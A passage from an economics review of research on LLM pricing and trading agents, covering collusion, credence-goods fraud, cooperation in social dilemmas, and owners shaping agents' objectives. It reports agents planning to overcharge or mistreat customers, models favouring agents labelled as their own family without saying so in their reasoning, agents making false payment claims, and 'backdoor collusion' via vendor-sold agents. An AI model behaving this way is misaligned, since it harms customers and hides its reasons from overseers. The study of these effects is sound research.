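With the profit wording, all pairs charged more than the Nash price of 1.47, and the untrained agents came closest to the monopoly price of 1.93. If both sellers in a pair had always charged the average price, their collusion index would have been about 0.95 for the untrained agents, 0.77 for the selfish ones and 0.55 for the moral ones. With the undercutting wording, the selfish agents priced almost exactly at the Nash level and the moral agents slightly below it.

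The wording affected prices more than the training did. Switching from the profit wording to the undercutting wording lowered prices by 0.20 to 0.31 when identical agents faced each other, while prices differed by at most 0.09 between selfish and moral pairs.

These averages are based on very little data. Each one includes 60 prices per seller, but they come from only three runs. The moral agents also rarely changed their price once they had settled on one, so 20 consecutive prices from such an agent provide little more information than a single price.

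The paper's profit charts also mislabel the two sellers' joint Nash and monopoly profits, 44.6 and 67.5, as profits per agent. A seller in a perfect cartel earns half of 67.5, so on these charts it would appear to earn less than the Nash profit.

The results also differ between accounts of the project. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, a policy note by three of the four researchers (Chen, Hansen and Lu), cites the 2025 version of the paper and reports that the selfish agents settled at the monopoly price. In the February 2026 version, these agents charged 1.73. Moral agents priced lower than selfish ones in both accounts, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

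### Why did the moral agents charge less?

In theory, the *homo moralis* agents should have charged more. With the weight of one half used in training, the *homo moralis* formula gives a price of 1.71 when the game is played once, well above the Nash price. Repeating the game doesn't reverse this, because the shared price that two such sellers would most prefer is the monopoly price.

Lu and colleagues nevertheless describe the moral agents' below-Nash prices as consistent with a Kantian preference for outcomes that could be universalised. That would make sense if the agents also put themselves in the buyers' place, but the formula they were trained on leaves buyers out. If both sellers charge 1.44, each earns about 21, less than at the Nash price, so neither would want the other to do the same.

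The training may instead have given the model a more general moral disposition. The training prompts described the moral agent as having a "Kantian moral concern" for "the right thing to do". In ordinary writing, such phrases are at least as likely to suggest fairness to customers as consideration for a competitor. Narrow training can have broad effects, as with the model that suggested hiring an assassin after learning to write insecure code. Chen and colleagues report that the moral training raised GPT-4o's score for resisting attempts to bypass its safety rules from 0.22 to 0.84, although none of the training examples concerned safety. But neither account gives a score for the selfish agent, so it is unclear whether the moral content caused the improvement.

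The selfish agent's answers about self-driving cars also suggest that the agents did not follow the formulas exactly. Lu and colleagues asked the agents to imagine riding in a car that must either kill its passengers or hit 20 pedestrians, and to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to buy a car programmed to save the pedestrians. The selfish agent's average answer was 20 if the other passenger was a family member and 88 if it was a coworker, although its own life was at stake in both cases. It rated a car that would always protect its passengers close to 0. An agent that counted only its own payoff would want the protective car, regardless of who the other passenger was.

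However, a moral disposition cannot explain why the selfish agents also charged less than untrained GPT-4o. With the profit wording, selfish training lowered the price by 0.11, more than half of the 0.20 reduction from moral training. One possible reason is that every training example described a single encounter with an opponent whose behaviour was already fixed. Both agents may have learned to ignore how a rival would respond later, which sellers need to consider to sustain high prices. The remaining gap between selfish and moral agents is small and could be due to chance, given only three runs each.

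When a moral agent faced a selfish one, it charged more than its rival, as the theory predicts, but the differences were only 0.03 and 0.01. To separate the explanations, researchers could train agents on the same formula without moral language, or have the agent imagine itself in a buyer's place as well as the other players'.

### People collude less when the buyer is a person

There is better evidence that concern for buyers can weaken collusion among human sellers. In *Social Preferences and Collusion* (Cotten, Li and Santore, 2020), pairs of people repeatedly chose how much to produce. In one version, another participant was the buyer and earned nothing if the sellers held output down to the collusive level. In the other, nobody played the buyer. Sellers chose collusive quantities less often and earned lower profits when the buyer was a real person.

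The buyer had no decisions to make, so it could not retaliate against the sellers. This makes it likely that the sellers gave some weight to the buyer's earnings. According to the theory in the previous section, giving them weight lowers the price even when sellers meet repeatedly.

The sellers in the experiment knew that one particular person would go home with less money, which made the harm unusually visible. Managers who set prices for thousands of strangers may feel much less concern. A pricing prompt also gives a language model very little information about who will pay. The only mention of customers in the prompt Lu and colleagues used is that none would pay more than $4.51.

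### Sellers who know more than their customers

Objectives that explicitly mention the customer had much larger effects in a market for what economists call credence goods. Car repair is an example, because a driver often cannot tell whether the car needs an expensive repair, or even whether the garage did the work it charged for. Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated such a market in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both the sellers and the customers.

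Four sellers compete for four customers. Each customer is equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and gains 10 if the seller solves it. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. Each seller posts a price for each treatment. A customer who stays away gets 1.6, and one who visits a seller must pay whatever the seller charges. The seller can therefore give every customer the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

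Erlei and Meub varied the sellers' objective by adding a sentence to their prompt or leaving it out. For each objective, they ran 50 markets in which sellers and customers met only once. The sellers stated in advance how they would treat each customer, so the researchers could see their intentions even if no customers came.

| Objective in the sellers' prompt | Average prices (cheap, expensive) | Customers who bought | What sellers intended |
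|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | 5, 7 | None | Cheap treatment at the expensive price |
| None given | 5, 8 | None | Cheap treatment at the expensive price |
| Care only about fairness between seller and customer | 4, 8 | None | Mostly honest, with some unneeded expensive treatments |
| Maximise the joint payoff of seller and customer | 2, 6 | Nearly all | Almost entirely honest |

The selfish sellers did worse than theory predicts. In theory, competition drives the higher price down to 3. Customers expect to get the cheap treatment, but they still come because a 50% chance of gaining 10 is worth the price. In the simulation, selfish sellers charged more than twice as much and lost every customer.

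The fair sellers also lost every customer, although they intended to be mostly honest. At prices of 4 and 8, a customer gains 4 on average from an honest seller, compared with 1.6 from staying away, but loses 3 on average with a dishonest one. Customers saw only the prices and could not tell which kind of seller they faced, so they did not benefit from the fair sellers' concern for them.

The sellers with a joint-payoff objective succeeded because they charged low prices. Customers would still have lost an average of 1 by buying from a dishonest seller at a price of 6, so customers who thought carefully about fraud would have avoided these sellers too.

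In another version, customers could see which treatment they received, and sellers had to charge the matching price. All the customers bought from sellers with no stated objective, who charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. The margin was 2 on the cheap treatment and 1 on the expensive one, so these sellers had an incentive to undertreat, and they generally intended to. The customers seem to have looked at the prices and ignored the incentive created by the margins.

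Customers always bought when sellers were legally required to fix the problem, whatever the sellers' objective. The selfish sellers still overcharged, but this only moved money from customers to sellers.

Erlei and Meub also let the same agents meet for 16 rounds, without the obligation to fix the problem. Prices fell and most customers entered the market within a few rounds, but selfish sellers still planned fraud almost every time. The four customers together would have earned about 102 by staying away in every round. They earned 55 with selfish sellers whom they could recognise from round to round, compared with 160 when the selfish sellers were anonymous. Customers who could recognise sellers kept returning to those who had cheated them as long as prices were low, although they could have avoided them. When sellers had no stated objective, customers instead earned more if they could recognise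 them (184) than if they could not (103).

Both other-regarding objectives raised the combined income of sellers and customers to between 340 and 350 out of a possible 384, compared with about 155 and 244 for selfish sellers. But both objectives had drawbacks.

Fair sellers often gave the expensive treatment to customers with small problems. This can narrow the gap between the seller's gain and the customer's by making the customer worse off. For example, at prices of 3 and 7, a customer with a small problem gains 7 from the cheap treatment and the seller gains 1. The expensive treatment leaves the customer with 3 and the seller still with 1, which is more equal but reduces their combined gain by 4.

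Sellers with a joint-payoff objective lost 60 on average over the 16 rounds, while their customers gained 405. The objective gave these sellers no reason to charge enough to cover their costs, because a price only moves money from the customer to the seller and so cancels out of their joint payoff.

A single sentence largely determined whether GPT-5.1 planned to cheat its customers, whereas GPT-4o kept reciprocating cooperation even when told to be purely self-interested. GPT-5.1 is a newer model, and the researchers also prompted it to reason and plan ahead, so the failure of persona prompts in the earlier study may not generalize. However, every agent in this market was a copy of GPT-5.1, and other models might respond differently to the same sentence.

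### Do models care about one another?

A language model might also give weight to the welfare of other AI agents without being told to. In a market, this could raise prices if the other agent is a competitor. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether models act as if other models' welfare mattered. They placed five models in seven work settings and recorded behaviour such as comforting another agent, giving up resources for it or adding protections for it to an experiment. On average, Claude Opus 4.8 showed such behaviour 38 per cent of the time, compared with between 27 and 32 per cent for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3.

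The overall average is a poor guide to behavior in markets because it combines kind words with help that requires a sacrifice. In the setting closest to competition, one agent in a shared computing queue had just enough capacity to finish its work on time, and a second could make progress only if the first gave up some of its places. Grok was the most willing to give up places, followed by GPT-5.5, although these two had the lowest overall averages. Claude was among the less generous models.

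An agent's regard for another agent also depended on which model the other appeared to be. In a procurement task, Claude could share resources with another agent, and the researchers varied both the agent's underlying model and the name Claude saw. Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 in 51 per cent of cases when it was labelled as Claude Opus 4.8, but to Claude Opus 4.8 in 15 per cent when it was labelled as GPT-5.5. The label clearly affected sharing, and the researchers detected no effect from the actual model. Across all the settings, Gemini also favoured its own family on average, whereas Grok treated other Grok models worse than models from other families.

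This matters for pricing because competing firms may use the same model. The sellers in Fish and colleagues' experiments were not told that their competitor was also a language model, so the results cannot show whether sellers would charge even more if they recognised a related model. If a Claude seller favoured a Claude competitor as in the procurement task, it might undercut that competitor less. But the agents in the procurement task were giving resources to a coworker rather than giving up sales to a rival, and they had no instruction to maximise profit.

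The motive is also uncertain. Cassel and colleagues stress that they measured only apparent regard, which might come from a general habit of being helpful or from an assumption that the agents share a goal. Claude's explanations did not make the motive clear. It usually said that sharing would maximise efficiency when the other agent had a Claude label, and that it needed to focus on its own task when the other agent had a different label.

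The same bias could harm customers directly if they also use agents. Cassel and colleagues give the example of a lender whose agent offers less credit to customers represented by GPT agents than to those represented by Claude agents. The lender's agent would treat borrowers differently for a reason unrelated to their ability to repay, and might never mention this in its stated reasoning.

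## When does an agent's objective lead it to defect on a partner?

Going easy on another agent hurts buyers if the two agents are competitors, but it is valuable if they are business partners. Undercutting a cartel and cheating a partner are both defection in a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two firms are developing a component together, and each can do its full share of the work or skimp. In the Cournot market from the first section, each seller has a comparable choice between holding output at the cartel level of 30 units and producing 40.

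| | Both cooperate | One defects (defector, other) | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project: payoffs | 65, 65 | 90, 10 | 25, 25 |
| Joint project: effect on outsiders | none | none | none |
| Cartel: profits | 1,800, 1,800 | 2,000, 1,500 | 1,600, 1,600 |
| Cartel: buyers' surplus | 1,800 | 2,450 | 3,200 |

In both games, a selfish player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The games differ in that buyers pay for the cooperation in the cartel. Each defection lowers the total in the joint project (from 130 to 100 to 50) but raises it in the market once buyers are included (from 5,400 to 5,950 to 6,400).

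Hammond and colleagues define collusion by whom it harms, and they call the opposite failure "conflict", in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate although people want them to. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) define cooperation problems by whether a given set of agents could improve its joint welfare. By that definition, a cartel is a success if the set contains only the sellers, though they warn that agents can use cooperative skills to exclude others.

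### How much concern is enough?

In the joint project, a selfish agent gains 25 by defecting on a partner that cooperates, and 15 by defecting on one that defects. Now let the agent add a times its partner's payoff to its own. If the partner cooperates, the agent compares

cooperate: 65 + 65a

defect: 90 + 10a

and cooperates once a reaches 25/55, or about 0.45. The Kantian agent, *homo moralis*, instead puts a weight k on what it would get if its partner did the same. It compares 65 with 90·(1 − k) + 25k, and cooperates once k reaches 25/65, or about 0.38. The table adds the guilt term from the theory of inequity aversion, which subtracts g times the agent's lead over its partner.

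| What the agent maximises | Cooperates with a cooperator if | Cooperates with a defector if |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | never | never |
| Own payoff plus a times the partner's | a ≥ 0.45 | a ≥ 0.23 |
| Kantian objective with weight k | k ≥ 0.38 | k ≥ 0.27 |
| Own payoff minus g times its lead | g ≥ 0.31 | never |

Altruistic and Kantian agents always cooperate if their weights are above the thresholds in the middle column. With somewhat smaller weights, they cheat a partner that cooperates and cooperate with one that cheats. An agent with a = 0.3 does this because it gives up less by cooperating with a cheat than with a cooperator (15 instead of 25) and helps the partner more (65 instead of 55). A little concern for others can therefore give the partner a reason to cheat.

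Guilt disappears when the partner is ahead, so a guilty agent cooperates only with partners it expects to cooperate. The guilt weight that Lu and colleagues estimated for people, 0.24, is too small to make them cooperate in this dilemma, while GPT-4o's 0.61 is easily large enough. They trained their moral agent with k = 0.5, which is also above the threshold.

An objective tuned for one of the two games can cause harm in the other. A weight of −0.5 on the rival's profit lowers the one-shot price in the Cournot market from 50 to 34, but it raises the temptation to defect in the joint project from 25 to 52.5. A weight of 0.5 makes the agent a reliable partner but raises the one-shot market price to about 61.

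An agent can avoid this conflict by giving weight to everyone its actions affect. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.5 to each other party, including buyers. It still cooperates in the joint project, where there are no outsiders. In the cartel, producing 40 units instead of 30 earns it an extra 200, costs its rival 300 and benefits buyers by 650. Its utility rises by 200 − 150 + 325 = 375, so it defects. But this agent needs information about who the outsiders are and roughly how much they lose, which a pricing agent that receives only sales figures may not have.

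### Selfish learners in simulated worlds

Real partners usually have to learn how to cooperate or cheat rather than simply choosing between them, and one may be harder to learn than the other. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) was an early study of this in pairs of selfish Q-learners that used neural networks instead of tables.

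In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples that grow back after a delay. Each can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. Hitting earns nothing directly, but the shooter has all the apples to itself while the other agent is gone. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and much less if apples were plentiful.

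More patient agents were also more aggressive. Shooting takes time now and yields more apples later, so agents that gave more weight to future rewards shot more. In the theory of repeated games, patience makes cooperation possible because defecting brings a gain now and a loss later. An owner therefore cannot assume that asking for long-run profit will make an agent a better partner.

Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in the game Gathering, because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In Wolfpack, where two wolves earn more by catching prey together, larger networks instead led to more joint hunting, because coordinating is harder to learn than hunting alone.

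In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) added envy or guilt to the objectives of some of the five learners in each of two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody clears waste from the water supply, and clearing waste earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. In both games, an agent could give up 1 unit of reward to fine another agent 50. Selfish learners did badly in both games.

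Groups of five guilty agents solved Cleanup, with two of the five regularly clearing large amounts of waste. Envy did not help in Cleanup, because fining someone doesn't clean the water. In Harvest, a single envious agent was enough to protect the apples by fining agents that took too many, although the fines wasted a large part of what the group gained.

Guilt worked only if most of the group had it, and Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable". Envy did not have this weakness. It makes a seller undercut its rivals, but it can also make an agent a useful enforcer in a shared fishery if the agent has some way to punish others.

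### How much self-interest can a partnership tolerate?

Agents' owners could share the proceeds instead of changing what the agents care about, as Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*. Each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The game's self-interest level is the largest s at which cooperating is still the best choice, whatever the others do. If the level is high, partners need only a small stake in each other's success to cooperate.

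In the joint project, a defector facing a cooperator ends up with 90s + 10(1 − s), compared with 65 from cooperating. Defecting therefore gives the agent more only when s is above 55/80, or about 0.69. Willis and colleagues find a threshold of 0.75 for a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

How much each player must share also depends on who receives it. In one of the paper's three-player examples, each player's cooperation costs it 1 and gives 3 to one other player. Each player has to give away two-fifths of its reward if it shares equally with both others, but only a quarter if it shares just with the player whose cooperation benefits it.

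The self-interest level of a game like Harvest cannot be calculated with a formula, so in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated it by training agents on seven-player versions of both apple games. They first trained selfish agents while adding players one at a time, then lowered s in steps as training continued. They repeated the whole process from five random starting points.

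In the game Harvest, selfish agents managed the orchard well in groups of two to four, but groups of five or more stripped it because each agent bore a smaller share of the damage it did. Sharing rewards restored the orchard quite suddenly. The group's total reward averaged 295 when agents kept 33 per cent of their own rewards and 540 when they kept 29 per cent. In a version called Clean Up, agents could keep only about 25 per cent if the group was to do well. One agent became a full-time cleaner, picking no apples and living on its share of the others' rewards.

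These levels look very low because the rest of each agent's reward is split among six others. An agent that keeps 29 per cent receives about 12 per cent of each other agent's reward, so it weighs another agent's apple at 0.4 of its own. Harvest required a weight between 0.33 and 0.4, and Clean Up required one between 0.4 and 0.5. The joint project's 0.45 is in the same range.

The estimates are for agents that had already learned to be selfish. When Willis and colleagues started with agents that had only played alone, groups also learned to cooperate at slightly higher levels of self-interest, though more slowly. The exact boundaries are uncertain because each setting was run only five times.

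In a third game, cooperating was the better policy even for a selfish agent, so there was no dilemma. Five agents could eat red mushrooms, which gave a reward of 1 to the eater, or green ones, which gave a reward of 2 divided among everyone. Whichever kind they ate grew back in greater numbers, so an agent that ate green mushrooms would later share the rewards when others ate the extra ones. Agents trained directly in the five-player game ate almost only red mushrooms and earned less. Some agents that look greedy may be bad at pursuing their own interest, just as some sellers that look collusive have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable.

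A contract between rivals to share rewards would work like common ownership. If two Cournot sellers each gave the other 31 per cent of its profit, the one-shot price would rise from 50 to about 60.50.

### Moral rewards and selfish partners

Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi put a moral term into the reward an agent learns from, first with reinforcement learners and later with a language model. One version rewards the agent for the two players' combined payoff. Another penalises it for defecting on a partner that has just cooperated.

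The two rewards make an agent treat a selfish partner differently. In the joint project, an agent that maximises the combined payoff cooperates even with a partner that always defects, because 10 + 90 is more than 25 + 25. It gets 10 in every round while its partner gets 90. An agent with a penalty above 25 for betraying a cooperator cooperates with partners that cooperate, but is free to defect on a partner that defects.

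According to *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, a 2025 paper on morally charged dilemmas, studies of morally trained language models show that ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but may also make models easier for self-interested agents to exploit.

Training a model to follow a moral theory is becoming easier. *MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model on written moral dilemmas and tested it on dilemmas unlike those in training. The model's score for agreement with utilitarian choices rose from 0.21 to 0.96, and a separate model's score for agreement with duty-based choices rose from 0.21 to 0.66. Training in virtue ethics worked poorly. But nobody in a written dilemma adapts to the model's answers, as a selfish trading partner would after soon noticing that the model never walks away from a deal.

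### Do reasoning models free-ride?

Language models that reason at length before answering should be better at recognizing that defection brings a higher payoff. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, with a public-goods game in which seven copies of one model played 15 rounds.

In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. With all seven agents in one group, each token in the pool returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, tokens to its contributor, so a selfish agent contributes nothing. An agent would contribute only if it valued each other agent's payoff at least about 0.56 times as much as its own.

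Each round, agents also chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to give another agent one token or to take three away. Including a separate allowance for sanctions, each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everybody contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of 5 tokens or fewer | Tokens earned per round |
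|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than the top four models, none of which reason before answering. Lu and colleagues found a similar split between GPT-4o and two small reasoning models. People in an earlier experiment with the same design contributed 18.3 on average.

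It is less clear that reasoning is the cause. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the comparison also reflects differences in how companies train their models. Within o3-mini, average contributions rose with reasoning effort, although the high-effort figure comes from a single run that swung widely between cooperation and defection.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also deliberately left any goal out of the prompts, so the models had to choose their own. In the explanations the paper quotes, a generous model and a free-riding one both appealed to their own payoff. Llama wrote that contributing would raise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff", while o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise what it got. Contributing nothing does maximise a player's payoff in a single round, but copies of o1-mini earned 7 tokens a round less than copies of Llama.

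Llama did well partly because it played only with copies of itself. If six agents contribute everything and a seventh contributes nothing, the free rider earns about 67 tokens before any sanctions and the others earn 47. The six could make free riding unprofitable if each spent one token on punishment, which would take 18 tokens from the free rider in total. People in the earlier experiment punished more often than they rewarded, by 1.66 to 1. The models that don't reason rewarded at least twice as often as they punished, and GPT-4o never punished. Withholding rewards from free riders might also deter them, but no experiment in the study put a free-riding model among generous ones.

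These experiments were run in early 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. The evidence on newer models comes from other games and is mixed. Anthropic's agents defected on one another in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, whereas GPT-5.1, which reasoned before acting, planned to treat customers honestly when told to maximise the joint payoff. Reasoning seems to make a model better at pursuing whatever objective it has, which is a problem mainly if that objective is selfish or if nobody has specified one.

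### Reciprocity

Unconditional concern fails against selfish partners because it gives them no reason to change. Reciprocity does give them one. Its best-known form is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Over 100 rounds of the joint project, the payoffs are:

| Agent and partner | Agent's total | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates, with a partner that always defects | 1,000 | 9,000 |
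| Tit-for-tat, with a partner that always defects | 2,485 | 2,565 |
| Tit-for-tat, with another tit-for-tat player | 6,500 | 6,500 |

A selfish partner that understands tit-for-tat will cooperate with it if the partner is patient enough. Cheating once and then making amends gains 25 now but loses 65 − 10 = 55 in the next round, so it brings no net gain if the discount factor is at least 25/55. Cheating forever gains 25 now but loses 65 − 25 = 40 in every later round, so it brings no net gain if the discount factor is at least 25/65.

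These fractions equal the altruist's and the Kantian's thresholds. The altruist cooperates because it cares about the 55 that its partner would lose. Under tit-for-tat, a selfish agent that defects loses the same 55 itself, one round later. A patient selfish agent can therefore be as reliable as an altruist, as long as its partner retaliates and the two keep interacting.

Reciprocity has practical weaknesses. Willis and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that it can be hard to tell when a partner is shirking. Also, if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other and average a payoff of 50 a round instead of 65. These weaknesses would be a serious problem for agents like those in the vending-machine simulation, which made false claims about payments and tended to answer misconduct with more misconduct.

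Two agents that would each reciprocate cooperation can still defect on each other indefinitely if both begin by defecting.

Reciprocity between sellers is worse for buyers when it succeeds in sustaining cooperation. In the cartel at the start of this section, a seller that expands to 40 units for one period gains 200. If its rival plays tit-for-tat, returning to the cartel output while the rival retaliates costs the seller 300 in the next period, so a discount factor of two-thirds is enough to hold the price at 70. Sellers that adjust their output every day have discount factors far above that. A seller playing tit-for-tat retaliates against a price cut that helps thousands of customers exactly as it would against a broken promise. Customers make no move in the sellers' game, so the seller has no action of theirs to reciprocate.

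## Would a self-interested owner choose a self-regarding agent?

An owner who wants only profit may earn more by using an agent with a different objective. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a rational player can gain by appointing an irrational agent, because opponents adjust to the agent they face. Economists call this strategic delegation. John Vickers applied it to firms in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out which incentives profit-seeking owners would give their managers. The model may suit software better than human managers, since the owner of a pricing agent can often set its objective directly.

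### A bonus for every sale

In the Cournot market from the first section, two plain profit maximisers produce 40 units each and earn 1,600. Suppose owner 1 changes its agent's objective to

π₁ + t₁·q₁

so that the agent counts a bonus of t₁ for each unit it sells. No money changes hands. The agent simply behaves as if a unit cost 10 − t₁ to make. If owner 2 sets a bonus of t₂, agent 1 produces

q₁ = (120 + 2t₁ − t₂)/3

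and owner 1's real profit is (120 − t₁ − t₂)·(120 + 2t₁ − t₂)/9. This is largest at t₁ = (120 − t₂)/4. Against a plain profit maximiser, the best bonus is therefore 30. Agent 1 then produces 60 units, agent 2 cuts back to 30, and the owners earn 1,800 and 900. Producing so much would lose money if the rival stayed at 40 units, but it pays because the rival retreats.

Owner 2 can do the same, and both owners are choosing their best bonus only when each sets it at 24.

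| Bonus (owner 1, owner 2) | Units | Price | Profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 40, 40 | 50 | 1,600, 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 24, 0 | 56, 32 | 42 | 1,792, 1,024 | 3,872 |
| 24, 24 | 48, 48 | 34 | 1,152, 1,152 | 4,608 |

An owner choosing between no bonus and a bonus of 24 earns more with the bonus whatever the other owner does, but if both choose it, both earn less than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and buyers benefit from it. The resulting price is the same as if each agent put a weight of 0.25 on buyers' surplus, although neither owner cares about buyers.

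Fershtman and Judd's managers instead maximise a weighted sum of profit and sales revenue. In this market their formula gives a weight of 2.4 on revenue and −1.4 on profit, so the owner would penalise its manager for earning profit. The outcome also depends on which part of the objective owners can adjust. If they can change only the weight on the rival's profit, each chooses −1/3 and the price is 40.

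An owner could also order its agent to produce a fixed quantity. Fershtman and Judd point out that if demand is certain, two owners who each order the ordinary Cournot quantity are also in equilibrium and avoid the trap. But an agent under a fixed order cannot respond to changes in demand, and responding to them is a large part of the reason for having an agent.

A monopolist has no incentive to distort its agent's objective because it has no rival to influence. Among competing sellers, the incentive weakens as their number grows. With ten sellers, the equilibrium bonus is about 11, which still lowers the price buyers pay from 21 to about 11.

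### Softer agents when sellers set prices

When sellers of differentiated products compete on price, owners instead want an agent that is visibly reluctant to undercut, because a rival usually responds to a higher price by raising its own. Fershtman and Judd prove that owners in such a market discourage sales, which pushes prices above the ordinary one-shot level.

The effect is substantial in the logit market that Calvano and colleagues used. In equilibrium, each owner deducts about 0.19 from its agent's score for every sale. This raises the price from 1.47 to 1.64 and each owner's profit from 22.3 to 28.6. The increase closes more than half the gap to the monopoly profit, without threats, messages or repeated interaction.

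One owner can start this alone. If its rival keeps a plain profit maximiser, the best deduction is about 0.24, which raises the owner's profit to 23.7 and the rival's to 29.4. Each owner would prefer the other to soften competition, but both gain either way. Most pricing software sets prices rather than quantities, so this is probably the more relevant case, and it is the one that harms buyers.

Laboratory evidence only partly supports the theory. In Huck, Müller and Normann's *Strategic delegation in experimental markets* (2004), owners in a quantity market could pay managers for profit alone or add a sales bonus, and they rarely added the bonus. In another quantity-market experiment, by Barreda-Tarrazona, Georgantzís and colleagues, owners chose pay based on relative performance more often than pay based on profit and revenue, but they used less extreme weights than the theory predicts.

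In *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, Potters and Yang (2019) tested both kinds of competition with 180 participants. Owners chose how much weight their agents put on the other owner's payoff, and everyone saw the weights before the agents moved.

| Competition resembles | Predicted weight on other owner | Weight implied by average choice |
|---|---|---|
| Setting quantities | −0.29 | −0.28 |
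| Setting prices | 0.67 | −0.16 |

The prediction failed in the price-setting game because the agents already competed less aggressively than their incentives implied, so their owners had no reason to make them even less aggressive. The same may be true of language models that charge supracompetitive prices when told to maximise profit.

### When rivals cannot see the objective

A bonus works only if the rival's agent responds to it. Suppose owner 1 secretly sets a bonus of 24 while the rival expects a plain profit maximiser and produces 40 units. Agent 1 produces 52, the price drops to 38, and owner 1 earns 1,456 instead of 1,600.

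Announcing the bonus is not enough either, because the owner can secretly remove it afterward. If the rival believes the announcement and both agents produce 48 units each, owner 1 earns 1,152. Without the bonus, its agent would produce 36 units and owner 1 would earn 1,296. The rival should expect this, so the sellers return to 40 units each. Secrecy therefore hurts buyers in the quantity market, but it helps them in the price-setting market because it keeps owners from committing to softer pricing.

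Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that hidden contracts cannot serve as commitments if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems between owner and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thought these conditions would typically fail. Terms that an owner adopts for ordinary reasons, such as motivating the agent or sharing risk, may then also commit the agent in its dealings with rivals. A software example might be a shop that can afford only a pricing tool built to maximise sales. Rivals who know this would expect aggressive pricing without seeing the shop's settings.

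A change in American disclosure rules provides some evidence that visibility matters. From 2006, listed companies had to publish more detail about executive pay. *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment* (Bloomfield, 2021) found that large firms in Cournot-type industries responded by adding revenue-based pay for their chief executives. Their industries also shifted towards higher production spending and lower margins. Bloomfield (2018) studied the same rule and found no such response among smaller firms or firms that compete on price. One would expect this pattern if owners were using pay to influence rivals, but it does not prove that the new pay packages caused the lower margins.

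### Prompts, products and published code

A system prompt, the instructions a language model receives before any conversation, is a weak commitment. Hadfield and Koh note that these prompts are generally hidden. An owner can also rewrite one in a minute. Fershtman and Judd assumed that contracts stay in force for a long time, so managers would eventually learn one another's incentives from repeated play. Rivals might likewise infer a pricing agent's objective from its prices, but that inference is out of date once the owner edits the prompt. Even a published prompt commits the owner only if rivals can check that it is the one in use.

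A vendor's well-known product comes closer, if customers cannot change its objective and switching takes time. Rivals also need to know who uses it, and Assad and colleagues could only infer which German petrol stations used pricing software. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of "backdoor collusion", where a vendor sells agents that keep prices high. Such a product could be easy to sell in a price-setting market, because even the first buyer would gain if rivals could see that its agent competed less aggressively.

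Published code can be a strong commitment if rivals can verify that the owner is running it and cannot replace it. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes an agent with irreversible instructions as a device that commits its owner to a strategy. It cites Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), who found partial folk theorems for games that delegates play only once. Under these theorems, the right instructions can support many outcomes that would otherwise require repeated play. If the agent is a neural network, however, rivals could have its complete code and still be unable to tell what objective it pursues.

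Owners may want this transparency themselves. Bagnoli and Watts report that visible contracts that depend on every rival's profit can support collusion. They also describe a model by Hughes and Williams (2008) in which firms voluntarily disclose their managers' contracts if disclosure is cheap. Fershtman and Judd note that a contract rewarding a manager for a competitor's profit could be illegal. A deduction for each sale looks much more innocent.

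### Giving one's own agent false figures

Visibility matters less if the rival's agent is a learner, because a learner adapts to its opponent's actions without needing information about the reasons for them. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, studied owners who enter private figures, such as their production cost, into agents that minimise regret over many rounds. In the games they analysed, average play approaches the equilibrium of the market those figures describe, whether or not the figures are true, so each owner has to decide which figures to enter.

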